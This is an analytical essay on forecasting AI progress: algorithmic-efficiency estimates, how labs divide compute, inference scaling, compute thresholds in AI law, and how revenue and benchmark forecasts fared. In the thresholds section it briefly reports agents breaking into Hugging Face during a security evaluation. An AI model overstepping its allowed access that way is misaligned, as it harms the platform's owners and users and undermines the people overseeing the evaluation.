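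Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the source of the sixfold figure, tries to avoid the problem. It uses 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, and then assumes:

capability = s × ln(C) + b

Here s is the benefit of more training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate s, Epoch AI compared models of different sizes within families that share one training recipe, so that only compute varied. It found that s was 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for the same performance therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

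The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on s, which comes from twelve models in three families made by Meta. Using only the first Llama family gives fivefold progress a year, Llama 2 gives fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The estimates are higher for families that gained less from extra compute, because more of the progress is left over and counted as algorithmic. Epoch AI distrusts the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, and puts the overall range at 1 to 50 times a year.

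Whitfill and colleagues did a similar subtraction using METR's time horizon instead of benchmark scores and got about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from a return to fixed targets. In December 2025 an analyst grouped models released since 2023 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then tracked the least training compute that had so far reached each level. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average.

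| Estimate | What it measures | Data | Yearly fall in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text | Language models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | About 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | METR's tests; slope from two model families | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) |
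| Epoch AI | Combined benchmark scores | 179 models; slope from 12 of them | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| December 2025 catch-up analysis | Cheapest model to reach each level | Models from 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

### Why the numbers disagree

Some of the spread comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining, while the benchmark scores of recent models also reflect later training and longer reasoning. Developers also try to raise their scores on popular benchmarks, so those scores may rise faster than general ability.

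Catching up is also easier than leading, because a lab that follows knows the target is reachable and can often distil from the model that reached it first. The rate of catching up helps predict how soon a dangerous capability will spread to smaller developers. A forecast of when some lab will first reach a capability needs the rate of progress at the frontier, which may be much lower.

One critic of the December analysis argued that a few inefficient models had produced its result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 probably used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so the next developer to match them looks unusually efficient. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute or less, although nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week.

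When the analyst reran the numbers without the two models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded that the two models were not the main cause. The average still depends heavily on one level, the one that Grok 3 reached first, where the compute requirement fell 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out that level lowers the average to about 25-fold, so the median is the safer figure. The critic is still right that catching up with a wasteful leader and catching up with an efficient one are different quantities, and that a single rate doesn't describe either.

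Epoch AI's review gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That interval is wide enough to change the answers to important questions, such as whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues study this question by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Acceleration then sustains itself if one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research effort by at least 15%, but a generous reading of surveys at Anthropic gives only 9%. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% is enough.

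### Gains that depend on scale

Epoch AI points out in its review that if algorithms became ten times more efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models' designs are not very different.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing improvements by experiment. They took a small modern language model and undid its refinements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most refinements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test still left the total reduction under 100-fold. Ho and colleagues' figures imply a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

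Their proposed explanation is that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. They trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes: Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, the earlier standard. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the two curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data also helps more at larger scale, and contributes another factor of 3.7. Smaller refinements bring the total to about 3,360-fold, of which the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% on a logarithmic scale.

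This undermines the idea of a single yearly rate. If researchers invented nothing new and labs only trained ever larger models of the current design, algorithmic efficiency would still grow by 63% a year measured against LSTMs, because the gain from the past switch to Transformers increases with model size. It wouldn't grow at all measured against an ordinary Transformer. A small developer with a fixed budget would see little of the gain measured against LSTMs, as would the largest labs if they stopped scaling.

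The evidence for this is suggestive but relies on a long extrapolation. None of the models in the experiments had more than 30 million parameters, and the curves extend several orders of magnitude past the data. The result is also sensitive to the slope for LSTMs, and few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, the ingredient that Patel and Han found most important at small scale. Scale may well account for much of the gain up to 2023, and data and later training for more of it since. Epoch AI leans that way in its review, noting that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

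### If compute growth slows

Scale-dependence is one way in which compute can produce what looks like algorithmic progress. The other is that compute pays for research, which is the mechanism in the slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues. The model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1−φ)

Y is the time horizon, which is some function F of effective compute, and E is experiment compute. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve, which rises with E. The exponent φ represents how much harder ideas become to find as A grows.

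Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^φ. This stays constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run:

growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × growth rate of E

If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to total research compute. Time horizons have also grown at a steady rate, which implies that a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute.

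OpenAI projects that compute will stay near its past trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. In the model, this slowdown delays month-long tasks at 50% reliability by four years. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period. The data also contain a hint that each extra unit of compute now yields less progress. If this effect is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

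Adding research staff to the model changes the result only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this calculation relies on a borrowed estimate of how well staff can replace compute. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure that from past prices, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive.

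### Why the past cannot settle it

The slowdown model fits the record from 2019 to 2025, but several other models would fit it too, because training compute, experiment compute, research staff and capability all rose together.

An extreme case from Cunningham and colleagues shows how badly the residual can mislead:

K = min(A, C) × C

In a hypothetical world where better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them, capability equals compute squared as long as algorithms are ahead of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, capability grows 16-fold, and an analyst who divides capability growth by compute growth will report fourfold algorithmic progress. Once compute stops growing, capability stops growing too, whatever researchers discover. But an analyst applying the standard formula to the earlier data would have predicted that capability would keep growing fourfold a year.

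Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that labs may have found scale-dependent methods because they were scaling. A lab that expects ten times more compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. A slowdown in compute growth would give labs more reason to look, and past data can't show what they would find.

The main explanations do make different predictions if training compute and experiment compute ever part ways.

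| Source of the measured gains | Training runs stop growing, experiments keep growing | Experiments stop growing, training runs keep growing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff and their ideas | Gains continue | Gains continue |
| Experiment compute | Gains continue | Gains fade |
| A few methods that work better at scale | Gains stop | Gains continue |

Epoch AI mentions a recent period in which models improved while training compute grew little. This period resembles the middle column and counts against the view that scale explains everything. We can't use it to separate the effects of staff and experiments, because both were still growing. Some of the improvement may also have come from models reasoning for longer when used.

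### What data would help

Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets how much compute each algorithm gets, independently of any lab's strategy. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments, as did Patel and Han, but both teams worked at scales far below the frontier. Repeating them with much larger models would show directly which gains depend on scale, but only a few companies could afford it.

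Whitfill suggests a substitute that economists often use, an outside event that changes a lab's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. A data centre that opened a year late because of a power supply problem might qualify. Researchers could then compare the lab's progress with that of rivals whose compute arrived on time.

Companies could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues' list includes the training compute of models since 2024, the share used after pretraining, and research spending divided among staff, experiments, data and running AI models for research. They found no public data on the last of these. With several years of such figures, outsiders could check whether algorithmic gains follow experiment budgets or headcount.

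A lab could learn how far staff can make up for missing compute by randomly assigning different amounts of each to its research teams. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The survey would cost almost nothing, but it would measure managers' beliefs about a slowdown that none of them has experienced.

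## What did compute forecasts miss about how computing power is used?

Compute is easier to count than ideas, but forecasters still have to choose whether to count all the AI chips in the world, the chips one company can use, or the arithmetic used to train one model. Outsiders can estimate the first two from chip sales, spending and electricity use. To estimate the third, they also need to know how the company divides its chips between training, research and serving customers, which companies have rarely published.

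### From the world's chips to one training run

Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2024. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These company estimates are rough. DeepMind's total could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how much of Google's stock goes to DeepMind. Anthropic's estimate starts from a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

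An AI company uses its chips mainly for pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference (running finished models for customers). Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate every attempt at a problem before the training process can reward the successful ones.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI calculated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

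Only a small part of R&D compute goes into the runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that part at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. MiniMax's figure falls to 12.2% without one family of models whose cost was hard to estimate. These figures are shares of spending, and the final run's share of the computation is probably somewhat higher, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

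These quantities combine into a simple formula:

training FLOP = W × s × d × f × u × t

W is the world's stock of chips, s is the company's share of it, and d is the fraction of that share used for the run. The other terms are the peak speed of a chip (f), the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice (u) and the length of the run in seconds (t).

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made this kind of calculation for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. For a training run lasting from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, with the leading company holding 9% and using 40% of its share for training. That comes to 648,000 H100-equivalents. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 30% utilisation, they would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months.

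### How three forecasts handled the division

In Dean's forecast, training runs take 40% of the leading company's compute until 2026 and 20% by the end of 2027, while research experiments grow from 4% in 2024 to 35%. Dean calls these numbers a best guess and is more confident in the projections of chip production.

The forecasting model in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has no term for how computing power is divided. Epoch AI first projected each year's largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, its performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, and sampled models from that distribution.

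In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. About 10 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The conservative and aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80 models for the start of 2027, so even the near-term projection is uncertain. Epoch AI's staff added up the electricity that all the projected runs would need, found the total for 2030 unreasonably high, and lowered the spending assumptions. This check limited the projected compute for training, but it didn't establish what share of a company's compute would go to training.

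Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, asked the same question for regulators. In April 2025 they counted two models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25. They projected that by the end of 2028 there would be 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25. They assumed that training's share of AI compute would start at 40% and later fall to 30%. This share is close to a frozen driver in their model, because it changes only once, on a schedule, regardless of what companies learn about the best use of their chips.

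### What Anthropic's disclosure changed

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that many took considerably less and that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

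This is a small amount of computation for a company of Anthropic's size. At 30% utilisation, the chips it had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. The much smaller stock it had a year earlier, about 209,000 H100-equivalents, would have taken less than three weeks. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute Anthropic had could therefore still have been badly wrong about its models.

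Outsiders had guessed too high because they had to infer training compute from indirect evidence. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had estimated the first training run of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly from prices and likely profit margins. After the disclosure, Nesov tried a pretraining figure about four times lower. To keep it consistent with the prices, he had to change his assumptions about how precisely the chips calculate, how efficiently they run and how much text the model is trained on relative to its size. Several combinations of these assumptions could fit the same price.

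The disclosure doesn't show that the projected model counts were wrong. Checking them would require knowing each model's training compute, which labs usually keep secret for competitive reasons. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. One company's smaller models are also weak evidence against the projections. Epoch AI counts only models with a new training run, so several Claude versions built on one pretrained model would count as one. Anthropic's largest models may also still be above the compute threshold.

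Any count that relies on outside estimates has a further problem. If the estimates are too high, the count is too, and it could match the projection exactly while both are wrong. The forecasts have not yet been graded, and this measurement problem is serious.

Parts of Dean's forecast are easier to check, because it gives each step separately.

| Quantity | Dean's projection | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
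| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Leading company's stock, late 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Share of its compute in training runs | 40% | About 5%, if final runs kept their 2024 share of R&D |
| Training run, July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Not public |

The first two projections have held up very well, but the third looks much too high. If OpenAI gave half its compute to R&D in 2025 and a tenth of that to final training runs, then d was about 5%, and the same formula gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP for all the models it released combined. The eightfold difference equals about 16 months of growth at Epoch AI's rate of 4.6 times a year.

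Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Dean's training runs may include large models that OpenAI never released, which Denain and Wu would count as research. But Dean put research experiments at only 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, whereas Epoch AI estimates that research and experiments took most of the R&D compute that year. So Dean's starting value was probably wrong, as well as the projected change.

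The company's share of the world's chips, s in the formula, can't keep growing either. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two leading companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in late 2026 spending was still tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

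Ignoring how compute is divided can also distort explanations of past progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had sped up over the previous year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After including the added compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. That share depends partly on whether the extra compute is credited to AI, since by his own account AI was the reason to buy it. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company can add AI labour much faster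 than anyone can build data centres.

### Inference becomes a second source of capability

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to an essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Forecasters could then treat inference mainly as an operating cost. The amount of inference compute determined how many people could use a model, but had much less effect on how hard a problem the model could solve.

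OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, changed that. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check teaches reasoning models like o1 to write out long chains of intermediate steps, notice mistakes and try other approaches. These models do better on hard problems when they can write more before answering, so users can get better results by paying for more computation.

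The extra training took little compute at first. The essay's best guess is that o1 was built on the earlier model GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would hardly have changed either score.

Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss (lower is better) with a general capability index supports the same point. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures.

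| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models. The figures don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because developers introduced the two together.

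### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that AI capabilities had accelerated on most of the four measures it examined. It tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each one to the data up to some date, predicting the following months, and repeating this with later and later dates. A curve therefore could not win merely by fitting past data closely.

Epoch AI's general capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all show clear acceleration. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

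The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, shows no acceleration. The test requires models to write working code for unusual machine-learning problems within five attempts and without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is hard to check.

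The timing of the speedup only loosely matches the arrival of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1's preview, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. These dates could easily be off by months because there are so few leading models each year. The cause is also hard to isolate because longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning arrived at almost the same time.

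A forecaster in 2023 who extrapolated training compute had no way to account for inference compute. When the role of inference compute changed, predictions based on the old relation between training compute and capability became too low.

### How much an agent can spend on a task

Once capability depends on inference, a model's test score depends on how much computation the tester allows. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied this limit for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and found that tests with common limits considerably understate what agents can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in a set of cybersecurity problems were solved only by agents with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. One simulated attack would take a human expert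 about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a model's time horizon. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the horizon at 80% reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

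The token budget also changes the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Across models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, with the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Applying the same correction would shorten that to about three months. A forecaster who extrapolates from low-budget scores can therefore get both the level and the rate of progress wrong, even when every test result is accurate.

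More tokens don't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its work, for example by running code. It also found that newer models did worse than older ones on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

Testers also can't tell from a model's training how far its performance can rise. Tillman (2026) points out in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving with more computation per task than they used in training. A safety test that stops at that amount could miss what a patient, well-funded attacker would get from the same model.

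### Compute thresholds as a safety rule

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. These thresholds are based on the assumption that training compute tracks capability, and therefore danger, reasonably well.

Anthropic's disclosure weakens that assumption for the higher threshold. A rule with only a 10^26 FLOP threshold would miss most of the 2026 Claude models. McCandlish added that such a rule had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform during a security evaluation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

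One drawback of lowering the threshold is that it would cover about twice as many models at the end of 2028, by Kumar and Manning's projections. At Epoch AI's sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold cut would also offset only about 15 months of that progress. Based on its model counts, Epoch AI had the opposite concern, that regulators would have to deal with hundreds of models or raise the threshold over time. Growing numbers of large models are a reason to raise the threshold, and more efficient training is a reason to lower it, so no fixed threshold will work for long.

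Official totals also leave out much of the compute behind a model's abilities. The Biden administration's former order on AI counted pretraining and later training but not the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the EU's rule does count. Generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as all of its pretraining. Neither rule counts the compute used to train the separate models that judge answers during reinforcement learning, and a threshold on training compute can't reflect how many tokens a user will later use.

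Low compute requirements for training also make secret projects easier, which was backslashN's main worry. Some proposals for international agreements rely on inspectors monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. At 30% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes three months on about 43,000 H100s, roughly 0.3% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Nesov replied that the relevant threshold is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used several times more than 10^26 FLOP.

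Even so, the essay by Epoch AI and DeepMind writers makes a good case for keeping compute thresholds. A company has to plan its training compute before a run begins, so regulators can act before the model exists. They can audit the figure afterwards and compare it across companies, which is much harder with test scores. The most capable models will probably still come from the developers who spend the most. A threshold also doesn't have to measure danger precisely if it only selects models for closer testing. On this view, falling below the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe.

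The essay also suggests regulating whole companies, which would avoid arguments about where one model's training ends and another's begins. Regulators would then need to know how each company divides its compute, which forecasters have been guessing. Anthropic has begun publishing this breakdown for itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log its chip-hours by purpose and let an independent auditor check the totals. They admit that it is hard to define which research improves capabilities. A company that wanted to look cautious would have a reason to classify borderline experiments as safety research.

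## Why were adoption and economic impact harder to forecast than test scores?

Even with complete records of how companies use their chips, forecasters wouldn't know how many people will use AI, what they will pay for it or how much faster they will work. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's benchmark scores and effects on the world at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

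Nearly three quarters of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they expected unusually fast progress.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
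| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | Low | 60% chance | Yes, to medium |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level | Medium | 30% chance | Yes, to high |
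| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level | Low | 65% chance | Yes, to medium |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level | Medium | 40% chance | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30% below the final score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The overall median of 40% looks nearly perfect because these errors largely cancelled. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and many respondents had expected companies to be reluctant to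 publish scores suggesting their models could carry out cyberattacks.

Respondents predicted the effects of AI less accurately than they predicted benchmark scores. They correctly doubted that models would invent new biological or chemical threats, but didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. They also expected far more public concern than there was. Revenue was the largest surprise. Of the respondents who gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the true revenue, only 58% were right, compared with 70% to 87% on the benchmarks.

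### How much of the revenue miss was real?

The question's wording might have led some respondents to forecast the year's total revenue instead of annualised revenue. Annualised revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, so for a growing company the December figure is higher than the year's total, and a forecast of the total would have been too low. But the survey's starting figure was also annualised, so respondents who multiplied it by an expected growth factor were forecasting annualised revenue. Of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full-year total.

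The starting figure was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI notes that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below $30.4 billion.

A more generous correction keeps the growth factor implied by the median forecast, which is 16/4.7, or about 3.4:

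6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $21.8 billion

Actual revenue was 1.4 times that. The original miss was 1.9-fold, so the old starting figure explains about half of it in proportional terms. The rest came from faster growth than forecast, as revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year. This is a small example of rerunning a forecast with actual inputs, but it can't identify the missing driver, because respondents who extrapolated revenue from past revenue had no separate terms for price, usage or anything else that might have changed.

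### The pattern in other years

Forecasters learned to predict technical progress by extending steady exponential trends. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that such methods work much less well for the economy, politics and culture. Epoch AI adds that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects. Both explanations fit the 2025 survey but fit forecasts from other years less well.

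*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined forecasts that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

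In that tournament, forecasts of test scores showed a clearer bias than the economic forecasts. The comparison is loose, because the economic questions were about things like the market value of technology companies, not sales of AI. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT was released or soon after.

Forecasts for 2026 have been too low for both test scores and revenue. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most experts on the same panel expected. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies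 passed $100 billion by July.

Broader economic forecasts did better. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, got about 75% of its predictions on adoption, products and company behaviour right, a better record than on deals and governments. The report also chooses what to predict, so some predictions may have been easy, but the result suggests that adoption isn't always hard to predict.

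The panel Todd joined belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. Before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so by May AI had almost reached the level forecast for the end of the year.

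The same people gave distant dates for artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

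This milestone depends on price as well as capability, and it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, not only those where AI has progressed fastest. An expert could therefore expect very good programming models soon and still give a late date for the milestone. Over nine months, the expert panel's average rating of AI's expected overall impact by 2040 rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

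### Was AI 2027 too fast?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave dated predictions for compute, capabilities, revenue and AI's contribution to research, so readers can check them against each other. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a pace of progress. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario's speed, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

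In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%, a figure that summarises the averages for each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, which the group considers less informative about AI's progress.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

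Uplift, the speedup that AI gives to the companies' own software research, was also well behind the scenario's forecast. Much of that gap comes from the starting estimate. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it set uplift in early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published its first trial of AI coding tools when the scenario came out. Uplift grew during 2025 from a lower level than the scenario assumed, and the group now thinks that by late 2025 it was about where the scenario had put it at the beginning of the year.

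In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Reality may have caught up somewhat, but the two grades aren't directly comparable because the group had dropped older predictions about benchmarks and compute, and now graded uplift from public and internal models separately. Uplift was still far behind the other measures except public attention, which was the scenario's largest error. But revenue moved well ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest company.

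The uplift result changed again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had accelerated to about twice its past rate. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

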